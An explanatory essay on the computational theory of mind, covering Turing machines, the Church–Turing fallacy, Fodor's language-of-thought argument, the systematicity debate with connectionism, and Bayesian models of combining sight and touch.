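# Computationalism as the default theory of mind: the case for treating thought as computation and the case against

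## What it means to say that the mind computes

Computationalism, or the computational theory of mind, is the view that thinking is a kind of computation, which brains carry out and other materials could carry out too. Bartlomiej Swiatczak (2011) rejected it, arguing that mental representations (inner states that stand for something, accurately or inaccurately) depend on consciousness. David Davenport (2012), in *Computationalism*, replied that computation can describe any physical process, including conscious ones, and that the theory is still "the only game in town". Which of them is right depends largely on what "computation" means.

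The idea that the mind computes is older than computers. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that reason is "nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting. According to Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts were the first to connect the modern mathematics of computation with the mind. They argued in 1943 that networks of neurons perform logical operations. Hilary Putnam brought the idea into philosophy in the 1960s. Jerry Fodor, who called it the "only game in town", argued in 1975 that computation is the only workable theory of thinking. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, still describes computationalism as the main paradigm in cognitive science, though more a cluster of positions than a single theory.

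### The Turing machine

The standard account of computation comes from a 1936 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. At the time, a "computer" was a person, and businesses, governments and laboratories employed thousands of them to do sums by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes Turing's machine as an idealised model of such a clerk at work. *Turing Machines* (De Mol, 2018) explains that Turing devised it to compute real numbers.

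A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of cells, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head sits over one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. At each step it can write or erase a symbol, move one cell left or right, and change state. What it does depends only on its current state and the symbol under the head, and a finite table lists the response to every combination.

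A parity checker is a machine that determines whether a string of 1s and 0s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. It has two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even because it has read zero 1s. Each 1 it reads switches the state, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. At the blank cell after the last digit, the machine writes its answer and stops.

| Current state | Symbol under the head | What the machine does | Next state |
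|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | moves right | Even |
| Even | 1 | moves right | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | moves right | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | moves right | Even |
| Even | blank | writes E | stops |
| Odd | blank | writes O | stops |

Given the string 1101, the machine starts in Even. The first 1 sends it to Odd, the second sends it back to Even, the 0 leaves it there, and the last 1 sends it to Odd. It then writes O, which is correct because the string contains three 1s. The machine only has to keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, so two states are enough for a string of any length. Harder tasks require using the tape for scratch work. No fixed number of states is enough to check whether a string has as many 1s as 0s, because the surplus of one digit over the other can grow without limit. A Turing machine can do it by moving back and forth along the tape, crossing off one 1 and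 one 0 at a time.

### One computation, many materials

The table doesn't specify what the parity checker is made of. It could be a wheel with one half painted Even and the other Odd, and a lever that gives it half a turn for every 1 and leaves it still for a 0. It could be a small silicon circuit whose output voltage switches between high and low with each pulse. It could also be built from neurons, at least the idealised ones of McCulloch and Pitts, which either fire or do not, and which a designer can connect so that they perform AND, OR and NOT. If one neuron's firing stands for Odd, then after each digit that neuron should fire if exactly one of two things is true: it was already firing, or the digit was a 1. That condition is (firing already OR digit is 1) AND NOT (firing already AND digit is 1), which takes four logical operations. A loop that feeds the result back in for the next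 digit completes the machine.

Implementation is the relation between an abstract computation, such as the table, and a physical system that carries it out, such as the wheel. In *What is Functionalism?*, Block (1996) uses a near-identical parity machine and calls this relation "realization". He adds that a device implements the table only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs, so passing through the right sequence of states on one occasion is not enough. For example, if the third digit of 1101 had been a 1, the wheel would have turned to Odd.

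Since the same table can run on brass, silicon or nerve cells, parity checking is multiply realisable, meaning that the same process can exist in different materials. Nobody disputes this for parity, but Putnam made the much more contentious claim that it holds for minds, arguing that a Martian with a silicon body could share our mental states. Colombo points out that computationalism entails that biological and non-biological systems could have the same kind of mental state, so critics who doubt this on empirical grounds also cast doubt on computationalism.

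Computation is a process that turns inputs into outputs by following rules that do not depend on the material carrying it out. Digestion also turns inputs into outputs, but it is not computation, because its rules concern acids and enzymes. A device of wheels and levers that went through the same pattern of steps would not digest anything. The definition covers more than Turing machines, because the rules need not operate on separate symbols one at a time.

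### The Church–Turing thesis

Turing's machine looks feeble, but much of its importance comes from a claim about how much it can compute. Logicians call a method "effective" if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, produces the result in a finite number of steps when followed without error, and requires no equipment beyond paper and pencil and no insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in the mid-1930s, is that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person can obtain by an effective method.

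Most logicians accept the Church-Turing thesis. Church's definition of the computable functions was very different from Turing's, yet both define the same functions, as do later definitions by others. Turing held that every argument for the thesis ultimately rests on intuition.

Church's thesis does not show that the brain computes, because it concerns only what a person can calculate by following rules with pencil and paper. People often misread it as saying that a Turing machine can do whatever any mechanism can do, and conclude that the brain, being a mechanism, computes. Even John Searle, a leading critic of computationalism, made a similar mistake in 1992 when he wrote that the possibility of simulating the brain on a digital computer follows trivially from the thesis. Whether a Turing machine can simulate every physical system depends on the laws of physics and remains an open question.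 A system whose quantities vary continuously, for example, can take values that no Turing machine could ever write out, so perfect simulation looks impossible and the question is how close an approximation can get.

The philosopher Jack Copeland named the mistake the Church–Turing fallacy. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examines attempts to repair the argument with a physical version of the thesis and finds that none of them works. The bold version holds that Turing machines can compute whatever any physical system does. Piccinini thinks this is false, since genuinely random processes would be counterexamples. Even if it were true, it would apply to storms and stomachs as well as brains, and computationalists wanted a fact that distinguishes thinking from other physical processes. The modest version, that Turing machines can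 match any *computing* mechanism, is quite plausible, but it applies to the brain only if the brain is a computing mechanism, which was the point in dispute.

If other evidence establishes that neural processes are computations in the ordinary sense, the Church-Turing thesis implies that some Turing machine computes the same functions. It is easy to forget this condition and commit the Church-Turing fallacy, which is to infer from the thesis alone that machines can reproduce mental processes. In The Brains Blog's *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini describes finding that his own entry on artificial intelligence in a 2006 encyclopedia asserted that, if Turing's thesis is correct, stored-program computers can reproduce mental processes.

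### Symbols, meanings and mental states

The parity checker responds only to the shapes 1 and 0. The form of symbols, which rules can act on, is their syntax, and what the symbols mean is their semantics. The table fixes only the syntax, so the same state can have different meanings. If each 1 records a press of a light switch, each 0 records a minute without a press, and the lamp starts off, then Odd stands for "the lamp is on". If the 1s instead record a cat going through a cat flap, and the cat starts indoors, Odd stands for "the cat is out". The machine can also be wrong. If one press of the switch goes unrecorded, the machine may be in Odd while the lamp is off.

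The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* defines a representation as an object with semantic properties such as reference or truth, and a mental representation as a mental object with such properties. For example, my belief that the lamp is on is a mental representation. Researchers disagree about whether computation requires representation. Fodor insisted that it does, but Turing's definition does not require it, since his symbols need only be finite in variety and possible to write and erase.

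Functionalism, which readers often confuse with computationalism, is the separate view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. Block explains it with the parity machine, whose state Even is fully defined by a set of relations. When the machine is in Even, it stays there if it reads a 0 and switches to Odd if it reads a 1. Another 1 returns it from Odd to Even, and if it is in Even at the end of the string, it outputs an E. Functionalists think pain is like this, a state that is caused by sitting on a tack, for example, and that causes anxiety and a cry of "ouch".

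Functionalism is a theory of what mental states are, and computationalism is a theory of what mental processes are. Putnam held both. He identified mental states with the states in a machine table, but allowed the transitions between them to be probabilistic. Block and Fodor objected in 1972 that such a table has only finitely many states, while a person with unlimited memory and lifespan could think infinitely many different thoughts. Fodor's solution was to locate thoughts in the symbols the machine manipulates instead of in its states, because a short alphabet can form infinitely many strings. On this approach, one can hold that thinking is computation over symbols and still deny that a belief is defined by its function. A functionalist can also define pain by its causes and effects and deny that these amount to a computation. Many philosophers still assume that computationalism implies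 functionalism about beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* identifies as a mistake.

### Three claims of rising strength

"The mind computes" can mean at least three things, and arguments for one of them often turn up as arguments for another.

The modelling claim, that computer models usefully describe thinking, is a weak one. Piccinini observes that scientists in every field use computational models mainly because most of the equations they work with have no exact solution, so a computer has to approximate one. Meteorologists use such models without supposing that storms compute. A psychologist could likewise model memory on a computer while believing that the brain works more like a gland than a computer.

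Most philosophers use "computationalism" to mean the literal claim that thinking is computation, so that the brain thinks by carrying out a process that follows material-independent rules. Evidence for this claim has to bear on how the brain produces its results, so a program that gives the same answers as a person is not enough. Some writers make a slightly weaker claim. Rapaport's *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind* argues that computationalists should claim only that cognition is computable, meaning that some family of algorithms would produce what cognition produces, and leave it to neuroscience to discover whether the brain uses such algorithms.

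The sufficiency claim is that carrying out the right computation is enough for a mind, including conscious experience. Philosophers call this view computational functionalism. By conscious experience they mean phenomenal consciousness, which a state has if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Davenport proposes a version of the sufficiency claim, in which all of mental life, including consciousness, results from computation and is not tied to biochemistry.

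Each claim requires its defender to establish more than the last, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. Someone can accept the literal claim about reasoning and reject the sufficiency claim because they think experience depends on the specific physical or biological powers of living brains (biological naturalism). Rapaport shows that the reverse combination is also possible. He argues that if cognition is computable, anything that ran the right algorithms would really think, even if human brains think by some other means.

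### Versions of the view, and a misleading slogan

Defenders of the literal claim disagree about what sort of computation the brain performs. Classical computationalists hold that thinking follows rules on structured symbols, much as a Turing machine does. Connectionists hold that it is the activity of networks of simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighting some connections more than others, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The network learns as the weights change. In computational neuroscience, which starts from how actual neurons behave, many models are neither purely digital nor purely continuous. A neuron either fires or does not, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* notes, but its firing forms patterns that vary continuously in time. Classical and connectionist models are rivals, but they can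 overlap. Researchers routinely run neural networks on digital computers, and a suitable network can implement a Turing machine.

None of these schools needs the slogan that the mind is a computer program. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, reports that cognitive scientists often say something like this, and the slogan does capture the point about different materials. But it wrongly suggests that the brain must store instructions and be able to run others. Some machines do work that way. Turing's universal machine reads a coded copy of another machine's table from its own tape and then behaves as that machine would, and an ordinary laptop does much the same until its memory is full. Most Turing machines, however, are not programmable. The painted wheel checks parity without software, and an AND gate, the everyday example in *Objections to Computationalism*, also computes without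 any. Showing that nobody could reprogram a brain like a laptop therefore doesn't refute computationalism.

Computationalists identify thinking with a process that takes time and happens in a particular physical system, whereas a program is only a set of instructions. They don't think the process matches Turing's design in detail. His machine has unlimited memory, visits its cells one by one, and has no eyes or hands, while a brain has limited storage, does many things at once, and devotes much of its activity to sensing and moving. A classical computationalist who wants to show that some ability is literally computation has to specify which representations the brain uses, which basic operations it performs on them, and which rules govern the operations, and then explain how neurons do all this. C. R. Gallistel and Adam King, who defend the classical view, conceded in 2009 that there was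 not yet an explanation of how neurons do it.

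## Fodor's argument that computation is the only workable theory of thinking

Jerry Fodor did not think psychologists had to wait for neuroscientists before concluding that the mind computes. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that they were already committed to it, because every serious theory they had described thinking as computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

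1. The only "remotely plausible" models of thinking are computational.
2. A computation needs something to operate on, so these models presuppose a system of inner representations.
3. Since "remotely plausible theories are better than no theories at all", we should accept, provisionally, that the system exists.

Fodor defended the first two steps with examples from research on decisions, perception and language. On the usual theory of decision, a person wondering whether to take an umbrella considers the possible outcomes, estimates how likely each is, and weighs them by how much she wants them. She has to represent getting wet before it happens, even if it never does.

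A small disc nearby and a larger one further away can cast the same image on the eye. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century that the visual system unconsciously infers the scene from the image, and psychologists still build mathematical models on that idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor held that such inferences require representations to serve as premises and conclusions.

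Fodor held that a child learns the word "cat" by guessing that it refers to cats and testing the guess. She does not yet know English, so she must frame the guess in some other system. Fodor called this system the language of thought, or Mentalese. It has a stock of basic symbols that combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts and their arrangement. Nobody can observe their own Mentalese by introspection. To believe that the cat is out is to have a Mentalese sentence with that meaning play a certain role in one's reasoning and action, and to hope so is to have the same sentence play a different role.

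If learning a word requires a symbol that already has the right meaning, learning that symbol in the same way would require another language, and so on without end. Fodor stopped the regress by holding that nobody learns Mentalese. Many philosophers found it preposterous that people could have an innate symbol for carburettors. Fodor meant only that people do not acquire the concept by testing hypotheses, and he agreed that they need certain experiences to acquire it. Still, this part of his case depends on the assumption that hypothesis testing is the only way to learn what a word means.

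Daniel Dennett, reviewing the book, attacked the link between beliefs and inner sentences. A chess programmer had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's moves, yet nothing inside the program represented that belief. Fodor replied by distinguishing the representations a system operates on from the rules it follows. The chess program represents the positions of the pieces, and its tendency to move its queen early is a by-product of its rules. This reply preserves the second step of the argument, but it means that some beliefs we attribute to one another may correspond to no inner sentence.

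### Pylyshyn's version

In *Computation and cognition* (1980), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn starts from the view that people and computers are both physical systems whose behaviour follows rules that act on symbolic representations. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Pylyshyn calls computation "the only worked-out view of process" that meets two conditions: a physical system can carry it out, and it explains behaviour by rules operating on representations. The term "worked-out" leaves open the possibility that someone will work out another view later.

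Pylyshyn insisted in *Computation and Cognition* (1984) that computation was a literal empirical hypothesis about the mind, not a metaphor. Testing this hypothesis required more than matching a person's answers, and Fodor had drawn the necessary distinction in 1968. A program is weakly equivalent to a person if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also does so by the same kind of process. For example, one program might multiply 12 by 13 by adding up thirteen 12s, and another might use the method children learn at school. Both would answer 156, but the adding program would take much longer as the multiplier grew, so timing people on different multiplications could help show which program they resemble.

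Evidence of this kind was often inconclusive. Miłkowski (2018), in *From Computer Metaphor to Computational Modeling*, recalls John Anderson's 1978 argument that behavioural data could not settle whether people think in mental images, because rival models could fit the same results. Miłkowski proposes adding evidence from the brain, such as imaging and recordings from single neurons, and preferring models that make predictions about the brain that could turn out wrong. This departs from Fodor, who held that psychological explanation was independent of neuroscience.

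### How a physical thing can be rational

Fodor's second argument, which does not depend on the state of psychology in 1975, starts from the fact that thoughts tend to follow one another in sensible ways, so people who reason from true beliefs often arrive at further true beliefs. But brain cells respond to voltages and chemicals, and it is hard to see how they could respond to truth. Descartes concluded that reason must involve something beyond the physical.

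Modern logic suggests another answer. In 1879 Gottlob Frege showed how to write out deductive reasoning so that each step depends only on the form of the symbols. A machine can infer "P" from "P and Q", for example, by finding the symbol for "and" and copying whatever is to the left of it. If L stands for "the lamp is on", C for "the cat is out" and & for "and", the machine starts with L&C on its tape, finds the & in the second cell, and writes L.

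Nothing in this procedure involves lamps or cats, but it is reliable because of what & means. A sentence joined by & is true only if both of its parts are true:

| L | C | L&C |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | false |
| false | false | false |

L&C is true only in the top row, and L is true there as well, so the rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood, whatever L and C stand for. A machine could also follow the bad rule "given L or C, write L". If the lamp were off and the cat were out, it would start with a truth and write a falsehood. Logicians found rules that depend only on form and preserve truth, and Turing showed that a machine could follow such rules.

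The same rule works on longer sentences. It gives (A or B) from (A or B)&(C or D). To apply it to sentences of any length, the machine has to find the & that lies outside all the brackets by keeping count of the open brackets. This requires a tape, as does comparing the numbers of 1s and 0s in a string.

This argument shows that a physical thing can reason validly without anyone inside it who understands the symbols. It leaves open whether brains reason this way. Deduction is also a small part of thinking, although computers can follow rules for revising probabilities in light of evidence too. According to Rey (2018), Fodor himself was sceptical about a computational theory of central cognition, the general reasoning by which people decide what to believe.

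Critics also worry that the argument gives meaning no role in causing behavior. If only the forms of symbols have effects, it seems not to matter that a person's intention concerns the grocery store and not the post office, yet surely that is why she walks to the grocery store. Fodor replied that manipulating symbols is how meaningful thoughts have their effects. Others, including Ned Block and Tyler Burge, reject the assumption that mental computation responds only to form. On their view, the meaning of & can influence what a machine does with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a baseball's momentum, which affects whether a window breaks even though the window does not represent momentum. Both sides can accept that inferring L from L&C is a mechanical operation, but they disagree about what causes it.

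### Thoughts with parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that thoughts must have parts in the way that sentences do. One reason is productivity, which means that a person can in principle have an unlimited number of different thoughts. Block and Fodor had already used this fact against Putnam. Someone who can think about John's daughter can also think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on, limited only by memory. Symbols that combine would let a finite brain do this.

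The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that this ability was essential to human thinking. They pointed out that hardly anyone can follow a sentence such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", though it is grammatical. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that some sentences with many nested parts are easy, such as "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", and that the hard cases reflect the limits of memory. But productivity is still an idealisation, since nobody has more than a finite number of thoughts, and a sceptic can decline to explain an ability that nobody fully exercises.

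Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore put more weight on systematicity, the fact that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Nobody is able to think that John loves the girl but unable to think that the girl loves John. This is what you would expect if thoughts are built from parts, since both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. It would be surprising if people learned a language by memorising a phrase book, because you can learn one line of a phrase book without learning the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that animals' thoughts were systematic too, and that it would be strange to find a creature that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

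Inference is systematic too. Anyone who can infer "the lamp is on" from "the lamp is on and the cat is out" can draw the same kind of inference about anything else. A single operation that detaches one part of any sentence joined by & would be enough to explain this pattern. This version of the argument supports computation, whereas the systematicity of thoughts alone shows at most that they have structure. A person could accept that thoughts have structure without believing that the processes operating on them are computations.

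### The quarrel with connectionism

By the 1980s connectionist networks were a serious alternative to symbol-processing models, and many researchers concluded that the classical view was no longer the only workable one. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied by comparing two simple machines that infer A from A&B. In the classical machine, which works like the tape machine above, the expression A&B contains A as a part. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" joined to another labelled "A", so that activity in the first causes activity in the second. The labels are only for human readers, and swapping them would not change how the network behaves. The node for A&B doesn't contain the node for A, so a designer could include one without the other.

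A designer can build a network that represents both the thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John, but can just as well build one that represents only the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism does not explain why all the minds we know of are systematic. Connectionists could fix this by making their networks process structured symbols, but then the networks would only describe how the brain implements a classical system.

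Some critics replied that thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, or that evolution could have made it systematic without inner sentences. Others, including David Chalmers and Paul Smolensky, argued that a network can have structured representations whose parts are not laid out side by side. A single pattern of activity across many units can encode "John loves the girl" so that further operations can recover John, the girl and their roles. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that such representations could not explain systematic inference the way the classical theory does. Murat Aydede suggested that a network of this kind might count as classical, since its operations respond to the structure of what it represents.

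*Systematicity*, an early experimental study, reports that people generalised from the structure of a task, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had claimed, and that two widely used types of network did not generalise as well. Tensor networks, which are designed to process relations, overcame this limitation.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran a more direct comparison in 2023. They showed 25 people 14 instructions in an invented language, each with the correct response, a row of coloured circles. "Dax", for instance, meant a red circle, and adding "fep" meant producing the circle three times. The participants then responded to ten new instructions, and about 81% of their responses were exactly right. Lake and Baroni also trained a standard neural network on a long series of similar puzzles. The words changed meaning from one puzzle to the next, so the network had to infer them from the examples each time.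 It scored about 82% on the task that people had done, but got nothing right on benchmark tests that required longer outputs than those in its training.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing about networks in general makes them systematic, not that no network could be. Lake and Baroni's network supports their point, because it became systematic through a particular kind of training. But if every child goes through something like that training, the training could explain why all people are systematic.

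Evidence from 2025 was mixed. Tim Woydt and colleagues argued that networks trained in Lake and Baroni's way succeed only under narrow conditions, and that human-like systematicity was still missing. Yukang Yang and colleagues found that when Llama 3, a large language model, completed abstract patterns, some of its components turned words into something like variables, others predicted the next variable, and others retrieved the corresponding word. Nobody had designed the model to do this. If that is typical, networks may match human reasoning partly by learning to process symbols, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said they would have to do.

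C. R. Gallistel and Adam King applied the argument to memory. The western scrub jay remembers what food it hid, where and when, and can combine these records to work out which items have probably rotted. The possible combinations are practically endless, and no one could predict which ones the bird will need. Gallistel and King think that only a memory that stores symbols and retrieves them on demand could handle this. Peter Dayan and John Donahoe argue that realistic networks can do it without such a memory.

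This dispute is within computationalism. A connectionist network's rule for passing on signals does not depend on what the network is made of, so the network computes just as a Turing machine does. Fodor and Pylyshyn also stressed that connectionists, like themselves, believe in mental representations. The two sides disagree about whether those representations have parts and whether the rules respond to the parts. If connectionism turned out to be entirely right, that would refute Fodor's language of thought but not the claim that thinking is computation.

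### When the lack of a rival counts in favour of a theory

The rise of connectionism exposed a weakness in the 1975 argument. "There is no other theory" described the psychology of the time, and within about ten years it was out of date. A defender can restore the claim by counting networks as computation too, but this makes it less informative about how people think, though easier to defend. Davenport goes further, applying the slogan to computation in a very broad sense.

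The lack of a rival is good evidence for a theory if the theory already explains a lot in detail and people have searched hard for alternatives. Otherwise it may only show that the subject is young. If there is a 40% chance that nobody has yet proposed the true theory of thinking, then even a theory with no existing rival is at most 60% likely to be true. Fodor's wording is consistent with this limit, since someone can be "provisionally committed" to a theory while expecting a better one. His argument gives a good reason to work on computational theories and a weaker reason to believe them.

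Barrett, Pollet and Stulp (2015) made the historical case against the slogan in *Evolved biocultural beings (who invented computers)*, a reply to Gregory Bryant, who had called the view of the mind as digital computation the only game in town. They suggested that he "needs to get out a little more" and noted that phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, and the luminiferous ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, had also been the only games in town. The ether is an especially uncomfortable precedent for Fodor. Physicists reasoned that light is a wave and waves need a medium, so there must be one, much as Fodor reasoned that thinking is computation and computation needs a medium of representation, so that medium must exist.

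Barrett and colleagues also observe that people have always compared the brain to the most impressive technology of the day, including mills and hydraulic systems. This is a weaker point, because nobody built detailed models of memory or language out of mills. Their strongest evidence is that rival theories exist. These include dynamical theories, James Gibson's theory of perception without inner representations, and Anthony Chemero's account of cognition as an interaction between an organism and its environment. So Fodor's claim that computation is the only workable theory is false. But Barrett and colleagues acknowledge Andy Clark's argument that some processes, such as those involving language, are "representation-hungry" and hard to explain by sensing and moving alone. Fodor's examples, decision and language, are processes of this kind, and the rival theories have the most left to explain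 about them.

Dietrich (2000), in *Cognitive Science and the Mechanistic Forces of Darkness*, suspected that many critics resisted computationalism because they disliked being compared to machines, much as people once disliked being compared to apes. He may be right about some of them, but their motives have no bearing on whether it is fair to compare computationalism to phlogiston. More usefully, he calls computationalism a "theory schema", which tells researchers broadly what a theory of mind will look like but not which functions the mind computes or which experiments to run.

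Miłkowski similarly thinks that "the computational theory of mind" is a misnomer, because computationalism is too abstract to make almost any specific predictions about brains. He prefers to call it a research tradition, Larry Laudan's term for a family of theories that share some commitments and change over time. Classical models, connectionist networks and models of spiking neurons all belong to it. Miłkowski readily gives up some of the tradition's early arguments. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for example, inferred from the flexibility of human behaviour that the mind must be a universal machine like Turing's. Miłkowski replies that human behaviour is flexible but not unlimited, and that much simpler machines can be flexible too. He keeps the commitment that nervous systems compute and that cognition requires information processing.

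On this reading, the failure of one model, or even of the whole language of thought hypothesis, does not refute computationalism. Researchers have to judge it by whether its models keep improving. Miłkowski compares early and recent models of working memory and thinks that they do. But no single experiment could show the tradition to be false, so its survival is weaker evidence for it than survival would be for a theory that made risky predictions.

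### How widely people accept it

Computationalism was most influential in cognitive science in the 1960s and 1970s, and has faced more competition since. Dietrich could still write in 2000 that, insofar as cognitive scientists agreed on anything, they agreed that computationalism was their foundational assumption. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the narrower idea of a language of thought also has recent defenders in philosophy, neuroscience, experimental psychology and computational cognitive science. None of these judgements about the field is based on a count of researchers.

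Surveys of philosophers have asked about related views, but not directly about whether thinking is computation. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 philosophers. The closest question was about theories of consciousness, where functionalism came first with about 33%, ahead of dualism with 22%. But a philosopher could believe that reasoning is computation while rejecting functionalism about experience. About 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. Bourget and Chalmers also asked about John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing the language. Around two thirds said that there is no understanding in such a case. That counts against the idea that following the right rules is enough for understanding, but someone who shares the intuition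 can still hold that human thinking is computation.

Jolien Francken and colleagues (2022) surveyed 166 people at two meetings of the main scientific association for consciousness research, and a majority thought machines could be conscious. This does not show that most of them accept computational functionalism. Someone who believes consciousness depends on particular physical powers could also say yes, since engineers might one day build a machine with those powers.

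## What computational models explain about perception and behaviour

Computationalists can point to models that explain things people did not already understand. One of the clearest examples concerns sight and touch. In an experiment from the 1960s, people grasped a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look rectangular, and perceived almost exactly the shape they saw. But when people judge how rough a surface is, touch counts about as much as sight. It is not obvious why sight dominates in one task and not in the other.

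*Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (Ernst and Banks, 2002) proposes that the brain averages its estimates from sight and touch, giving more weight to whichever sense is more reliable at the time.

### The best guess from two senses

If you judged the height of the same object many times by sight, your estimates would scatter around some value. The standard deviation measures this scatter, the variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the reliability of a sense is 1 divided by the variance of its estimates.

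Suppose that sight gives an estimate of 50 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and touch gives 56 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The variances are 4 and 16, so the reliabilities are 1/4 and 1/16. Sight is four times as reliable and gets four fifths of the weight:

estimate = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 56 = 51.2 mm

If the errors of the two senses are independent, they partly cancel out and the reliabilities add up. Here the total is 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16, which means a variance of 3.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.8 mm. The combined estimate is better than sight alone, even though touch is much the worse of the two. A plain average, by contrast, would be worse than ignoring touch altogether:

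| Method | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Touch alone | 56 mm | 4.0 mm |
| Plain average | 53 mm | 2.2 mm |
| Sight alone | 50 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Average weighted by reliability | 51.2 mm | 1.8 mm |

If sight has weight w and touch has weight 1 − w, the variance of their weighted average is 4w² + 16(1 − w)², which is smallest when w = 0.8.

To test whether people follow this rule, Ernst and Banks asked four observers to judge the height of a simulated raised ridge, about 55 mm from edge to edge. The observers saw a three-dimensional picture of the ridge in a mirror. Beneath the mirror, out of sight, two motorised devices pushed back against their finger and thumb as a real ridge would. The experimenters could therefore make the ridge look one height and feel another. They could also make sight less reliable by scattering the dots that made up the picture.

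They first tested each sense on its own. Observers saw or felt two ridges, one after the other, for a second each, and chose the taller. By touch they needed a difference of about 8.5% of the ridge's height to be right 84% of the time. By sight they needed only 4% when the picture was clear, but 20% when it was noisiest. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations, so the weights can be calculated from them before the senses are tested together. Sight should get a weight of roughly 0.8 with the clear picture and 0.15 with the noisiest.

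Then the observers used both senses at once. One of the two ridges had visual and felt heights that differed by up to 6 mm, and the other had matching heights. If a ridge that looked 58 mm tall and felt 52 mm tall seemed equal to an ordinary ridge of 57 mm, sight must have had a weight of 5/6. The weights Ernst and Banks found this way were close to the predicted ones at every level of noise. Observers using both senses also told heights apart about as well as the rule predicts. None noticed the conflicts. The noise changed at random between trials, so their brains must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each ridge was presented.

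This explains why sight so often dominates touch, without a special rule in its favour. Sight is usually much more precise about size and shape, and when it isn't, touch takes over. The test was demanding, since the experimenters took their predictions from separate measurements and did not adjust them to fit. But they tested only four people, and the two senses never disagreed by more than 11%. Ernst and Banks thought that with a larger conflict the brain might disregard one sense.

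### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr argued in 1982 that a full account of an information-processing device has three levels. The computational theory specifies which outputs the device produces from which inputs, and why that is the right thing to do. The level of representation and algorithm specifies how the device encodes its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The level of hardware specifies what physically carries out those steps.

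At the first level, the sight-and-touch experiment explains which function is computed, an average weighted by reliability, and why that one is used, since no other average has less scatter.

The experiment leaves at least two possibilities open at the second level. The brain might keep a record of each sense's variance, calculate the weights and then take the average. Ernst and Banks suggested a simpler method, in which each neuron in a visual set responds most strongly to a particular height, and a matching set does the same for touch. If the brain multiplies the two patterns of activity, height by height, the product peaks between them, nearer to whichever pattern is more sharply concentrated. Noise in the picture would spread out the visual pattern and move the product's peak towards touch, without the brain having to represent a variance. Both methods can lead to the same judgements,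 so the judgements can't show which one people use. The experiment provides no direct evidence about the third level, because nobody recorded from any neurons.

Models like this one are often called Bayesian, because they describe how an ideal observer would combine evidence according to probability theory. Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, reports that they have also helped explain how people control their movements and find their way around. *Bayesian Perception* warns against concluding, when people perform almost as well as the ideal observer, that the model also describes the steps their brains go through. Bowers and Davis doubt even that people are close to ideal in general, since evolution tends to produce solutions that are good enough, not the best possible. The sight-and-touch experiment answers them well for judgements of height, because it measured how close people come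 to the ideal. It is weaker evidence about thinking as a whole because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, a person's perceptual system may obey Bayesian rules while the person's own judgements break them.

David Chalmers objects that a description of inputs and outputs omits the steps in between, which computer scientists usually count as part of a computation. The claim that thinking is literally computation is largely about those steps, so success at Marr's first level only partly supports it.

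### Forecasting a storm and having a storm

Ernst and Banks's formula predicts people's judgements, but that alone is no more reason to think that the brain computes than accurate weather forecasts are to think that storms do. Computationalists also claim that the brain has inner states that carry the two estimates, one from sight and one from touch, and that it produces the judgement by combining them.

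This addition is harder to spell out than it looks. Suppose someone puts an 800-gram weight at the 50 mm mark of a very light ruler and a 200-gram weight at the 56 mm mark. The ruler will balance at 51.2 mm. This balance point fits the formula perfectly and depends on the positions of the two weights, but we would not normally say that the ruler had computed an average. We might if a shopkeeper had built the same device to read off averages. Some critics argue that, on a loose enough definition, almost any object computes almost anything.

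In *How Computation Explains*, Richmond distinguishes models that only predict what a system does from models of the process by which it does it. He quotes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who said that to understand a magic trick we need to know how the rabbit got into the hat, not just predict that it will come out.

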